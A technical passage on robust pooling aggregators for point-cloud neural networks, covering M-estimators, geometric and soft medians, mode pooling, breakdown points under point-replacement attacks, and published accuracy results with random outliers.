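| Pseudo-Huber | α²(√(1 + z²/α²) − 1) | 0.38 | 0.48 |
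| Welsch | 1 − exp(−z²/(2α²)) | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Truncated quadratic | ½z² if z ≤ α, otherwise ½α² | 0.34 | 0.36 |

The slope of the penalty is how strongly a value pulls the result towards itself. Under the quadratic penalty, the pull grows in proportion to the value's distance from the result. Huber's penalty caps the pull at α, so the 5 pulls no harder than the 0.9, and pseudo-Huber is a smooth version of Huber's penalty. Under the Welsch penalty, the pull rises to a peak at distance α and then falls to nearly zero. Under the truncated quadratic, values beyond α have no pull.

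None of the four has a closed formula for the minimum, so the network has to run a solver in every channel. For Huber and pseudo-Huber the total penalty is bowl-shaped, so any sensible solver finds a minimum. Pseudo-Huber always has a single minimum, but Huber can have a range of them. For example, if a channel contains just two values, −2α and 2α, every u between −α and α gives the same minimum total.

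The Welsch and truncated quadratic penalties can have several local minima. In the nine-value example with the 5, the truncated quadratic has minima at 0.36 and 5, with total penalties of 0.25 and 0.64. Between 1.3 and 4.6 every value is more than 0.4 away, so the total is constant and a solver that starts there has no slope to follow. If the outlier were 20, the mean would be 2.6, which is in this flat region.

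Gould and colleagues therefore ran the solver twice, once from the mean and once from the median, and kept the better result. They expected a random search to do better still but did not try one.

In a single channel, the truncated quadratic can be minimised exactly by checking every possible set of values within α of u. As u moves along the line, this set changes only where u passes one of the 2n points that lie exactly α from a value. At most 2n − 1 non-empty sets therefore need checking, or 2,047 for 1,024 points. *A Polynomial-time Solution for Robust Registration with Extreme Outlier Rates* (2019) uses this kind of enumeration for one-dimensional problems that arise in aligning two point clouds.

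### Gradients without the solver's steps

A solver may take dozens of steps, and storing them all for training would use a lot of memory. Gould and colleagues avoid this with implicit differentiation, which needs only the final answer.

1. At the minimum, the pulls cancel: φ′(y − x₁) + … + φ′(y − xₙ) = 0.
2. Change one value xⱼ by a tiny amount. The minimum y must then move just far enough for the pulls to cancel again.
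3. Solving for that movement gives

dy/dxⱼ = φ″(y − xⱼ) / [φ″(y − x₁) + … + φ″(y − xₙ)].

φ′ is the slope of the penalty and φ″ is the rate at which that slope changes. The formula does not depend on how the solver found y, so the solver can include steps that have no derivative.

With the quadratic penalty, φ″ is 1 everywhere and each gradient is 1/n. With Huber's penalty, φ″ is 1 within α and 0 beyond it. In the example, seven of the nine values lie within 0.4 of the pooled value 0.47, so each has gradient 1/7, while 0.9 and 5 have gradient 0. Those two values still affect the result, but moving either slightly further out does not change it. With Welsch's penalty, φ″ is negative beyond α, so moving an outlier further away weakens its pull and the pooled value shifts in the opposite direction.

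The formula fails where the denominator is zero, as happens when the Huber objective is flat around its minimum. The truncated quadratic also has no ordinary derivative when a value is exactly α away from the estimate, but a one-sided gradient is enough for training in that case, as it is for ReLU layers, which replace negative numbers with zero.

### A trimmed mean that chooses how much to trim

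Under the truncated quadratic, each dropped value adds ½α² to the objective wherever u is, so for a fixed set of kept values, the best u is their mean. The full problem is to choose the set and u together, and a value is worth keeping only if it is less than α from u. The result is a trimmed mean in which α determines how many values are dropped.

On the original nine values, this rule drops only 0.9 and returns 0.34, the mean of the other eight. With the 5 present, it drops 0.9 and 5 and returns 0.36. The ordinary trimmed mean with k = 2 also drops the two smallest values in both cases, although neither is an outlier. The truncated quadratic would drop no values if they all lay close together, and could drop a third of them if that third lay far away on one side.

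Least trimmed squares, an older statistic, keeps a fixed share of the data but chooses whichever subset fits best, so it can drop values from one side only. Because solving this problem exactly takes a lot of computation in regression, *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Distributions via Iterative Trimming* (2020) approximates it by alternating between fitting the current subset and choosing a new one. The user still has to guess the share of bad data. *Outlier-Robust Estimation* (2020) instead assumes the number of outliers is unknown, and rejects as few measurements as possible while keeping the rest within a threshold.

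The truncated quadratic also requires a guess, but about the distance of the outliers rather than their number. The right distance depends on the scale of the features. Gould and colleagues set this distance, α, to 1 in all their point-cloud experiments. This choice may be less arbitrary than it looks, since a network trained from scratch can learn to scale its features to suit α.

### Treating each point's features as one vector

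Aggregating each channel separately can produce a vector unlike any in the data. For example, if three points have the feature vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), two of the three entries in every channel are 0. The coordinate-wise median is therefore (0, 0, 0), which is not even a weighted average of the three vectors.

The geometric median avoids this by measuring distances between whole vectors. It is the vector y that minimises

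‖y − x₁‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖,

where each xᵢ is now the full feature vector of one point and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. For the three vectors above, it is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). With a single channel, it reduces to the usual median.

Weiszfeld's algorithm is the standard way to compute the geometric median. It starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted mean of the vectors, where each vector's weight is 1 divided by its distance from the current guess. Each round takes about as much computation as a few ordinary means. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes its use in federated learning, where a server combines model updates from many computers, some of which attackers may control.

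For the gradient, Gould, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Problem Structure in Deep Declarative Networks*, extended implicit differentiation to penalties on the distance between whole vectors. If we set the penalty equal to the distance itself, their formula gives the gradient of the geometric median:

dy/dxⱼ = H⁻¹ · (I − rⱼrⱼᵀ) / zⱼ.

Here zⱼ is the distance from y to xⱼ, rⱼ is the unit vector in that direction, I is the identity matrix, and H is the sum of the matrices (I − rᵢrᵢᵀ)/zᵢ over all points. The term in brackets removes any movement directly towards or away from y. Moving a point directly away from y therefore does not change the median, but moving it sideways does, and this effect is smaller the farther the point is from y.

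With 1,024 points and 1,024 channels, storing one such matrix per point would take about a billion numbers for each cloud. Gould, Campbell and colleagues reduce this to about a million by multiplying the terms in a different order, but they still have to solve one system of 1,024 equations per cloud.

The medoid is simpler to define: it is the data vector with the smallest total distance to all the others. Like the median, it passes gradient only to the selected item. The soft medoid of Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann replaces this choice with a weighted mean in which

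weight of xᵢ ∝ exp( −(‖x₁ − xᵢ‖ + … + ‖xₙ − xᵢ‖) / T ).

The weights add up to 1. The soft medoid approaches the medoid as the temperature T approaches zero, and the mean as T grows. On the nine values with T = 1, it is 0.35 originally and 0.41 with the 5. The weight of the 5 is about 10⁻¹³ of the weight of a central value. Every point now has some gradient, through both its own term in the average and its effect on the weights.

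The temperature has to be chosen carefully for large clouds, because the exponent contains a sum over all n points. With 1,024 points, if one vector's average distance to the others is 0.01 more than another's, their sums differ by about 10. At T = 1, the more distant vector then gets about 1/28,000 of the other's weight, so the soft medoid behaves almost like the hard one.

Computing the soft medoid requires the distance between every pair of points, which means over half a million distances for a cloud of 1,024 points. On graphs, Geisler and colleagues reduced the computation by using at most 64 neighbours per node. Even so, each training epoch on Cora ML, a small citation network, took 8 to 30 times as long as with the ordinary aggregator.

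*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt et al., 2021) introduces a "soft median", which computes the coordinate-wise median and then weights each vector by its distance from that median. This requires n distances instead of the n² needed by the related method from a year earlier, so computation grows roughly linearly with the number of points.

### Pooling by the most crowded value

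The remaining approach takes the mode, the point where a channel's values are densest. *Robust Pooling Through The Data Mode* (Mukhaimar, Tennakoon et al., 2021) computes it in two ways.

The histogram method divides the range from −10 to 10 into 70 bins, each about 0.29 wide, counts the values in each and returns the position of the fullest bin. In the nine-value example, the fullest bin contains 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and its centre is 0.43 both before and after the replacement.

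The other method borrows from RANSAC, a procedure that proposes many candidate answers and keeps the one that agrees with the most data. Between 30% and 50% of the points serve as candidates. In each channel, the candidate with the most values within 0.143 of it (half the width of a histogram bin) wins. If all nine values in the example are candidates, 0.3 wins with five values, counting itself. Once 5 replaces one of them, the candidates 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 tie with four each. The 5 is too far away to add to their counts, but losing one ordinary value can make the result jump.

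Ideally, the mode would be the densest place in the full 1,024-dimensional feature space. But splitting each channel into two halves would create 2¹⁰²⁴ cells for about 2,000 points, so almost every cell would be empty and the fullest might contain a single point. Mukhaimar and colleagues instead find the peak of each channel separately and combine the 1,024 peaks. They argue that a trained network sends most points of an object to one region of feature space, in which case the separate peaks roughly coincide with the joint one.

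This argument requires one main cluster. Suppose three points have features (3, 3), two have (0, 1), two have (0, 2), two have (1, 0) and two have (2, 0). The most common value in each channel is 0, but no point has features (0, 0), and the points are densest at (3, 3). Outliers that form their own tight clusters can cause the same problem.

RANSAC and the truncated quadratic both use a threshold, but RANSAC only counts the values within that distance of a candidate answer. *A Polynomial-time Solution* points out that for the values 0, 0 and 3 with a threshold of 2, the answer 1.5 gets the highest count because it is within 2 of all three values, whereas the truncated quadratic drops the 3 and returns 0. *TEASER* (2020), also on aligning point clouds, explains that the truncated quadratic accounts for how the kept values are spread. Mukhaimar and colleagues partly avoid the problem by using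 data values as candidates, so 0 gets two votes and 3 gets one.

Their timings, from 2021, used batches of ten clouds and a feature table of 1,024 by 2,048 entries per cloud.

| Pooling | Training, one epoch | Testing | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 11 s | 3 s | 2 GB |
| Histogram | 9 s | 3 s | 2 GB |
| Truncated quadratic | 15 min | 2 min | 1.5 GB |
| RANSAC | 60 min | 10 min | 11 GB |

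RANSAC compares half the points with all the points, which takes n²/2 comparisons per channel. Its computation therefore grows quadratically with the size of the cloud, not exponentially as Mukhaimar and colleagues say, though it is still too much for one graphics card here. The truncated quadratic is probably slow because of its iterative solver, and enumerating the 2,047 sets instead might remove much of the slowdown.

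The histogram is fast but harder to train through, because moving a value slightly within its bin changes no count, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Mukhaimar and colleagues describe only the forward computation. A workable substitute would pass the gradient to the values in the fullest bin. This is less of a problem for RANSAC because its output is one of the data values, which can receive the whole gradient, as with the median.

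### What robust aggregators discard

All these aggregators reduce the influence of rare values, whether or not an attacker put them there. For example, if a channel is 1 for points on a mug's handle and 0 elsewhere, and 60 of the 1,024 points are on the handle, the maximum is 1. The median, the mean after dropping a tenth of the values at each end, the histogram and the truncated quadratic with α = 0.4 all give 0. A cup without a handle also gives 0, so with these aggregators the channel can't be used to distinguish it from a mug.

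For an odd number of points, the maximum of channel j is at least c if at least one point lies in the region where hⱼ(x) ≥ c, but the median is at least c only if more than half the points lie there. Max pooling can therefore detect that a part exists, while median pooling reflects only where most of the object is. Training can't fully fix this in PointNet, which computes each point's features separately, so a point on a mug's side has the same features whether or not the mug has a handle. Training can compensate more in DGCNN, because its features also depend on neighbouring points.

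*Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) cites earlier work in which the points that most influenced the pooled features were often corrupted outliers, and reducing their dominance could improve robustness. In a clean cloud, by contrast, the most influential points are real parts of the object, and Gould and colleagues' robust layers reduced PointNet's clean accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points. An aggregator uses only the feature values, so it cannot distinguish 60 points on a real handle from 60 points that an attacker inserted in the same place.

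## Breakdown points and what they guarantee

Statisticians usually measure an aggregator's robustness by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted data that can move the result arbitrarily far. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the idea to Frank Hampel's 1968 thesis and the usual finite-sample version to work by David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s. A high breakdown point keeps the pooled value finite, but a small finite shift can change a classifier's label, so it also matters how far corruption below the breakdown point can move the value.

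### Replaced and added data

Let T be a statistic and x a sample of n clean values. The replacement breakdown point is

(1/n) · (the smallest k for which replacing k values can make |T(y) − T(x)| as large as the attacker likes),

where y is the sample after the replacement. The addition breakdown point leaves the clean values alone and adds m arbitrary ones. It is the smallest fraction m/(n + m) with which the attacker can move T without limit. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) credits both versions to Donoho and Huber.

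Both operations are contamination attacks. Deletion, the only other kind of attack, cannot make these aggregators break down, because their results stay within the range of the remaining values.

The values for the simplest aggregators follow from counting:

- **Maximum and mean.** One value is enough. Changing a single value by M changes the mean by M/n, which has no limit if M has none.
- **Trimmed mean.** Suppose it drops t values at each end. If the attacker replaces at most t values, every value that remains after trimming lies within the range of the clean data. With t + 1 outliers at one end, at least one survives the trimming.
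- **Median.** As long as more than half the values are clean, the middle value lies within their range. Once the attacker replaces ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ values (half of n, rounded up), this is no longer guaranteed.

For a cloud of 1,024 points, the attacker needs this many points to cause breakdown:

| Aggregator | Replaced | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 103 | 114 |
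| Median | 512 | 1,024 |
| Geometric median | 512 | 1,024 |

The median's breakdown point is ½ in both columns, but an attacker who can only add points needs twice as many as one who can replace them. Some texts report the largest fraction that a statistic tolerates instead of the smallest that breaks it. For example, *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) gives 0 for the mean instead of 1/n.

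### M-estimators and the geometric median

Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that an M-estimator with a symmetric penalty has breakdown point ½ if a value's influence never decreases with distance but stays below a fixed limit. This covers the Huber and pseudo-Huber penalties. The result also holds when the influence falls to zero, provided the penalty grows without limit.

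The Welsch and truncated quadratic penalties level off, so this result does not cover them. According to *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), when an estimator gives points less influence the farther they are from the estimate, its breakdown point depends on the setup and is generally below ½.

With the truncated quadratic, outliers can determine the pooled value even when they make up less than half the data. Suppose k of the n values are outliers, all at one distant point. A pooled value at that point incurs the full penalty of ½α² for each of the n − k clean values. A pooled value among the clean data incurs ½α² for each of the k outliers, plus a penalty from the spread of the clean values. That added penalty can make the second total larger even when k < n/2.

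With α = 0.4, four outliers are enough to move the estimate arbitrarily far for the nine values used in the previous section (0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9), while moving the median that far takes five. If the attacker moves one 0.2, the 0.3 and both 0.4s to the same distant point, the total penalty is 0.40 there and at least 0.485 near the remaining clean values, so the minimum is at the outliers. If the clean values all lay more than 2α apart, two coinciding outliers would be enough for a cloud of any size.

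A short argument gives the breakdown point of the geometric median and limits how far the median can move before breakdown. Suppose the attacker adds k vectors to n clean ones, with k < n. Let m be the geometric median of the clean vectors, S the sum of their distances from m, and y a candidate for the new median at distance D from m.

1. By the triangle inequality, the total distance from y to the clean vectors is at least nD − S. This exceeds their total distance from m by at least nD − 2S.
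2. Each added vector is at most D closer to y than to m, so the added vectors favour y by at most kD.
3. The new median can be at y only if nD − 2S ≤ kD, which means D ≤ 2S/(n − k).

The limit does not depend on where the attacker puts the added vectors. In *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces*, Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang (2025) prove the limit for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality and give an example that reaches it.

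For k replaced vectors, applying the argument twice limits how far the median can move to 4S′/(n − 2k), where S′ is the total distance of the untouched vectors from their own median. With 1,024 vectors, this limit is about 4.5 times the average distance of an untouched vector from that median when 100 are replaced, and about 87 times when 500 are replaced. The breakdown point of ½ guarantees only that the limit is finite when fewer than half the vectors are replaced.

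### Why the breakdown point cannot exceed about one half

The mean, maximum, median and M-estimators are translation equivariant, meaning that adding c to every value adds c to the result. Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*, showed that no translation equivariant statistic can have a replacement breakdown point above ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, and that the geometric median reaches this bound.

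Suppose the observed values are 0, 1, 1,002 and 1,003. They could be the clean sample 0, 1, 2, 3 with the last two values replaced, or the clean sample 1,000, 1,001, 1,002, 1,003 with the first two replaced. If replacing two values could never move T by more than M, the observed result would have to lie within M of both clean results. Translation equivariance puts the clean results exactly 1,000 apart, so M must be at least 500. The attacker can make the shift as large as they like, so no finite M works. The same construction applies to any n, with half the values shifted.

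A similar argument limits every classifier, whether or not its aggregator is translation equivariant. A cloud made of 512 points from a 1,024-point chair and 512 points from a 1,024-point table differs from each original in 512 points. A classifier can return only one label for this mixed cloud, so it can't be correct for both objects if an attacker can replace 512 points.

Davies and Gather stress that the limit of ½ means little without equivariance. A statistic that always returns 0 never breaks down, and neither does one that clips its result to a fixed range. The histogram pooling described earlier always returns a value between −10 and 10, so its breakdown point is formally 1, even though moving a single value can change which of two bins is fullest.

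In comments published with their paper, Xuming He suspects that a claimed breakdown point of 1 is often a misuse of the concept, and Marc Genton and André Lucas propose that a statistic has broken down when its result no longer carries information about the clean data. Their definition suits classifiers better, because a classifier's outputs are all finite, but it still counts only a total loss of information as breakdown, and an attacker needs only to move the result enough to change the label.

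### How far the median can move

For the median, the range of possible results is known exactly. Let n = 2r + 1 and write the clean values in increasing order as x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, so that the median is xᵣ₊₁. If the attacker replaces k values, with k ≤ r, the new median lies between

xᵣ₊₁₋ₖ and xᵣ₊₁₊ₖ.

Hannu Oja states this interval in another of the comments on Davies and Gather. Before the attack, at least r + 1 + k values are no larger than xᵣ₊₁₊ₖ. The attacker can remove at most k of them, so at least r + 1 remain. That is a majority of the 2r + 1 values, so the new median can't be larger than xᵣ₊₁₊ₖ. The same argument with the order reversed gives the lower end of the interval.

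The attacker can reach both ends. Replacing the k smallest values with very large ones moves every remaining clean value down k places in the order, so xᵣ₊₁₊ₖ becomes the median.

In the nine-value example, r is 4 and the median is 0.4. Two replacements can move the median anywhere from the third value, 0.2, to the seventh, 0.5. In a cloud of 1,001 points, 100 replacements can move a channel's median anywhere from the 401st value to the 601st. If those 201 values lie close together, the median hardly moves.

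The argument also works for other positions in the order. After k replacements, the j-th smallest value lies between the clean values of rank j − k and j + k, if both exist. The result of a trimmed mean that drops t values at each end, with k ≤ t, therefore lies between

the mean of ranks t + 1 − k to n − t − k, and the mean of ranks t + 1 + k to n − t + k.

For the nine values with t = 2 and k = 2, the trimmed mean is 0.36 and can move anywhere between 0.24 and 0.56.

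Adding or deleting an even number k of values moves the median by only k/2 ranks, because the middle position shifts with the number of values. Replacing k values uses the same contamination budget as adding or deleting k, so replacement is the most effective way to attack a median.

### Features with a limited range

An aggregator breaks down in the strict sense only if an attacker can move its output without limit, which requires unlimited feature values. Many systems reject points outside a fixed region, and PointNet's features are continuous functions of the coordinates, so each channel has a smallest and a largest possible value within that region. An aggregator whose output always stays between these two values cannot break down in this sense.

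Suppose a feature's values are bounded, and let R be the difference between the upper and lower bounds. Replacing one of n values changes their sum by at most R, so replacing k values moves the mean by at most kR/n. With 1,024 points, ten replacements move the mean by less than 1% of R, while a single replacement can move the maximum by nearly all of R. The mean and the maximum have the same breakdown point, 1/n, but with bounded features and 1,024 points, one replacement can move the maximum up to about a thousand times as far as the mean.

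R must cover the whole region in which the attacker may put points. Suppose a channel takes values between 0 and 1 on the object but can reach 50 elsewhere in the permitted region. Ten replaced points can then move the mean by up to 10 · 50/1,024, or about 0.49, roughly half the channel's range on the object. Tighter limits on the coordinates improve the guarantee for the mean without changing the network.

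### Large jumps below the breakdown point

The mean's limit of kR/n holds for any clean data, but the median has no such limit because the gap between neighbouring values can be as large as R.

Suppose a channel is 0 for 501 points and 1 for 500 points, so its median is 0. Changing one zero to a one makes the median 1. A change to one point in 1,001 therefore moves the median across the entire range, even though its breakdown point is 501/1,001. The table compares the median with other aggregators, with the distance threshold α set to 0.4 for the two M-estimators.

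| Aggregator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 0.4994 | 0.5006 |
| Huber | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| Median | 0 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | 0 | 1 |

The mean moves by only 0.001. The estimate under Huber's penalty moves by 0.2, because the penalty caps each group's pull and the two groups almost cancel out. The median and the estimate under the truncated quadratic switch from one group to the other.

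Few channels are likely to split this evenly. But ReLU layers return exactly zero for many inputs, so a channel that responds to about half of an object could come close.

An attacker can also exploit an aggregator's cut-off by choosing a less conspicuous value that the aggregator keeps. In the nine-value example, replacing one of the 0.2s with 5 moved the truncated quadratic's result only from 0.34 to 0.36, because the rule drops the 5. Replacing it with 0.78 instead raises the result to 0.41, more than three times the increase, because the rule keeps the 0.78.

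*Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization* (Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir, 2023) applies this idea to networks of computers that train a model together. In simulations with 32 computers, the malicious ones sent the value that shifts the aggregator under attack the most. For a trimmed mean and for the truncated quadratic penalty, this value lies just inside the cut-off. For another M-estimator, where a value's pull fades gradually to zero, it lies at less than half the cut-off distance. The attacks disrupted training with all three aggregators. However, errors in that setting build up over many rounds of training, while a classifier pools only once or a few times per cloud, so the simulations don't show how often such an attack would change a label.

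### Small errors in many channels

The order-statistic interval applies to one channel, but the classifier head uses all of them. If each of d pooled values moves by at most δ, the pooled vector can move by up to δ√d in Euclidean distance. PointNet has 1,024 channels, so √d is 32, and a change of 0.01 in every channel moves the pooled vector by 0.32.

The effect on a class score can be larger. If the head were a single linear layer with weights of size 0.1, moving one channel by 0.01 would change the score by 0.001, and moving all 1,024 channels by that amount in the harmful direction would change it by about 1.02. This worst case may be out of reach, because the same inserted points have to cause all these movements and each point has only three coordinates to adjust. Median pooling makes the attacker's task somewhat easier in one respect, though, because an inserted value only has to lie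 a certain number of ranks above or below the median, and making it more extreme has no further effect.

The geometric median treats the feature vector as a whole, but the limit on how far it can move still depends on the number of channels, d. That limit is proportional to the average distance of the clean vectors from their median, which also grows in proportion to √d if every channel has a similar spread.

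*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) has a related gap. It uses the geometric median to combine scores from several language models, and proves an upper bound on the median's error and a lower bound on the error of any method. The parts of these bounds caused by corrupted scores differ by a factor of √d. This gap compares the geometric median with the theoretical optimum, so it is separate from the sum of errors over channels.

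### Nested pooling

Many networks pool small neighbourhoods first and the whole cloud later, and the thresholds of the successive steps multiply. Suppose a network divides 1,024 points into 32 separate groups of 32, takes the median of each group, and then takes the median of the 32 results. An attacker needs 16 points to control one group's median and 16 such groups to control the final result. The attack therefore takes 16 · 16 = 256 points, or a quarter of the cloud, compared with 512 for a single median over the whole cloud.

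A third level of medians would reduce the threshold to about an eighth of the points. Trimming 10% at each end on two levels gives a threshold of about 1%. These figures assume that the attacker chooses which points to corrupt. If the 256 bad points were spread evenly, eight to a group, every group's median would stay within the range of its clean values.

Overlapping neighbourhoods can help the attacker further, because one point then counts in several groups. Let there be G neighbourhoods of m points each, and let each point belong to at most s of them. To control half the neighbourhoods, the attacker needs at least half the places in each, or about Gm/4 places in total. Each corrupted point supplies at most s places, so the attack needs at least

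Gm/(4s) points.

Suppose a network like DGCNN used medians in place of maxima. With 1,024 neighbourhoods of 20 points, an attacker would have to control half the points in half the neighbourhoods, or 5,120 places in total. If no point belongs to more than 20 neighbourhoods, this takes at least 256 points. If some points belong to 100, the guarantee falls to 52 points, or 5% of the cloud. DGCNN's rule for choosing neighbours does not limit how many neighbourhoods a point can belong to.

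Replacing only DGCNN's last aggregator is weaker still, because the local maxima remain. If each point the attacker replaces belongs to the neighbourhoods of 20 others, it can corrupt 21 feature vectors in the first layer. Then 25 such points can corrupt up to 525 of the 1,024 vectors, which is more than half and therefore too many for a final median. The three layers that follow can spread the corruption further.

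PointNet++ has a different weakness. It spreads its centres as far apart as possible, so distant outliers are among the first points it selects. An outlier that is farther than the gathering radius from every other point is also alone in its neighbourhood. If a similar network had 32 centres and took a median over them, 16 well-separated outliers could occupy half the centres, even with a robust aggregator inside each neighbourhood. Limiting the range of the coordinates would leave less room for such outliers.

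### The threshold breakdown point

Newer work asks how much data an attacker must change to move a statistic by a chosen finite amount. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define this quantity for a threshold η as

(1/n) · (the smallest m for which replacing m values can move T by at least η).

As η grows without limit, this quantity becomes the ordinary replacement breakdown point. The reverse quantity, the m-sensitivity, is the furthest T can move when the attacker replaces m values.

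For M-estimators whose pull never weakens with distance, both can be computed from the sorted data. To raise the result as far as possible, the attacker replaces the m smallest values with very large ones, each of which pulls upwards with the maximum strength c. The result can rise from its original value θ to θ + η if

m·c + [φ′(xₘ₊₁ − θ − η) + … + φ′(xₙ − θ − η)] ≥ 0,

where φ′ is the pull of a value. The condition holds when the outliers pull upwards at θ + η at least as strongly as the remaining clean values pull downwards. A mirror-image condition covers movement in the other direction.

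This table shows the largest possible movement for the nine-value example. The trimmed mean drops two values at each end, and Huber's penalty has α = 0.4.

| Values replaced | Median | Trimmed mean | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | no limit | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | no limit | 0.56 |
| 5 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

If the head changes its label when this channel moves by 0.3, the attacker needs four replacements against the median and three against Huber's estimator, although both have a breakdown point of 5/9. If a movement of 0.2 is enough, two replacements defeat all three aggregators.

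Unlike the ordinary breakdown point, the threshold breakdown point of these estimators depends on how the clean data are spread. Ke and Avella Medina simulated samples of 1,000 values from normal, Cauchy and uniform distributions, using Huber's penalty and estimating the scale of the data from the same sample. When a sample had more extreme clean values, replacing the same number of values could usually move the estimate further.

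The idea has several precursors. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) discusses a δ-breakdown point for whole populations instead of finite samples. This is the least contamination that can shift an estimator by δ. Ke and Avella Medina also point to nearly identical quantities in work on differential privacy, where a data holder adds noise to published statistics to hide the effect of any one person's record.

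The definition of a breakdown point can be extended to hypothesis tests, which either reject or do not reject. A test's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of the data that an attacker must replace to reverse its answer, which is similar to the problem of changing a classifier's label. In simulations with normally distributed data, the fraction needed to overturn a rejection rose as the true mean moved away from the tested value, while the estimator's ordinary breakdown point stayed the same.

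## Tests with outliers and single inserted points

Most published tests of robust aggregators place outliers at random, as a faulty scanner might, and only a few use an optimiser to position them. Accuracy under random outliers is therefore a very loose upper bound on accuracy against an attacker who controls the same number of points.

### Random points in place of real ones

Gould and colleagues ran the most detailed random test in 2019. They trained six versions of PointNet on ModelNet40, with 2,048 points per object scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1. The versions differed only in the aggregator, which was the maximum, the mean, or one of the four robust penalties described earlier, with α = 1. Each network had 0.8 million parameters, which matches PointNet without alignment networks.

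At test time, they replaced a share of each cloud's points with points drawn uniformly from the ball. The table gives percentage accuracy for networks trained without outliers.

| Outliers | Maximum | Mean | Pseudo-Huber | Huber | Welsch | Truncated quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 86.3 | 86.1 | 85.4 |
| 1% | 32.6 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 85.3 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 83.9 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
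| 20% | 6.0 | 79.6 | 82.8 | 81.1 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| 30% | 5.6 | 70.9 | 74.2 | 72.2 | 77.6 | 83.2 |
| 40% | 5.4 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 55.4 | 63.1 | 75.6 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 32.9 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 44.1 | 57.9 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.1 | 27.1 | 30.6 |

With 1% outliers, or about 20 of the 2,048 points, the max-pooling classifier misclassifies two-thirds of the clouds. Half the volume of a ball lies beyond 79% of its radius, so about ten of the 20 outliers land in the outer shell, where most objects have few points. A single outlier there is enough to set a channel's maximum. With 10% outliers, accuracy is not much above 4.05%, the score of a classifier that gives every cloud the label of one of ModelNet40's largest classes (100 of the 2,468 test objects).

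Replacing the maximum reduced clean accuracy by between 2.1 points (Huber) and 3.7 points (mean and pseudo-Huber). With the truncated quadratic, clean accuracy fell by 3.0 points, and accuracy fell by only another 2.2 points with 30% outliers.

Breakdown points don't predict these results well. The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n and Huber's estimator has one of about ½, yet with 40% outliers their accuracies are 55.3% and 55.4%. Their penalties are identical for values within α of the pooled value, which would explain the similar accuracies if most feature values lay within that distance. The truncated quadratic does much better, although its breakdown point can be below ½.

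### Why the mean holds up

All the outliers lie in the ball, where PointNet's features are bounded, so the limit of kR/n from the previous section applies. Random outliers usually do less damage than that limit allows. Let m be a channel's mean over the clean object, u its average over the whole ball, and p the share of points replaced. The points that remain are a random sample of the object, so

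pooled value ≈ (1 − p)·m + p·u.

The pooled value moves a tenth of the way from m to u with 10% outliers and halfway with 50%. An attacker could do more damage by putting every outlier where the channel is largest, which would replace u with the channel's maximum in the ball.

The vector of u values is the same for every cloud, so random outliers pull all the pooled vectors towards one common vector. This probably raises the scores of the same few classes each time. Gould and colleagues' results for mean average precision, which measures how well each class's score ranks that class's objects above all others, fit this explanation. With mean pooling and 50% outliers, mean average precision was 62.3% and accuracy was 32.9%. With the truncated quadratic, they were 85.3% and 57.9%. The scores still ranked the clouds fairly well, even when the highest-scoring class was wrong.

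A network can learn to correct a shift that is the same for every cloud. If p is fixed, recovering m takes only a subtraction and a rescaling, both of which the first layer of the head can do. Gould and colleagues also trained networks with the same share of outliers as in the test, and the accuracies agree with this:

| Outliers | Maximum | Mean | Pseudo-Huber | Huber | Welsch | Truncated quadratic |
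|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.4 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 86.6 | 85.5 |
| 20% | 76.2 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 | 85.5 |
| 50% | 72.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 83.9 |
| 90% | 29.7 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 65.3 | 61.8 |

With 50% outliers, accuracy with mean pooling rises from 32.9% to 84.0%, and the truncated quadratic loses its advantage. Even max pooling reaches 72.0%. With 90% outliers, only about 205 real points remain and mean pooling shrinks the differences between objects to a tenth of their original size, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

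These are the best conditions for a defence, because each network was tested on the same kind and proportion of outliers as it was trained on, whereas an attacker could change both.

### Mode pooling and outliers that form surfaces

Mukhaimar and colleagues, who proposed pooling by the mode in 2021, remark that the mean and the median do not reduce the effect of outliers, based on a test with 50% outliers. Gould and colleagues' results partly support this, since accuracy with the mean fell by 52 percentage points at that level. But the mean was still far more accurate than the maximum, and with 10% outliers its accuracy fell by less than one point. The remark is reasonable for very heavy contamination but wrong as a general rule, at least for the mean. Gould and colleagues did not test the median.

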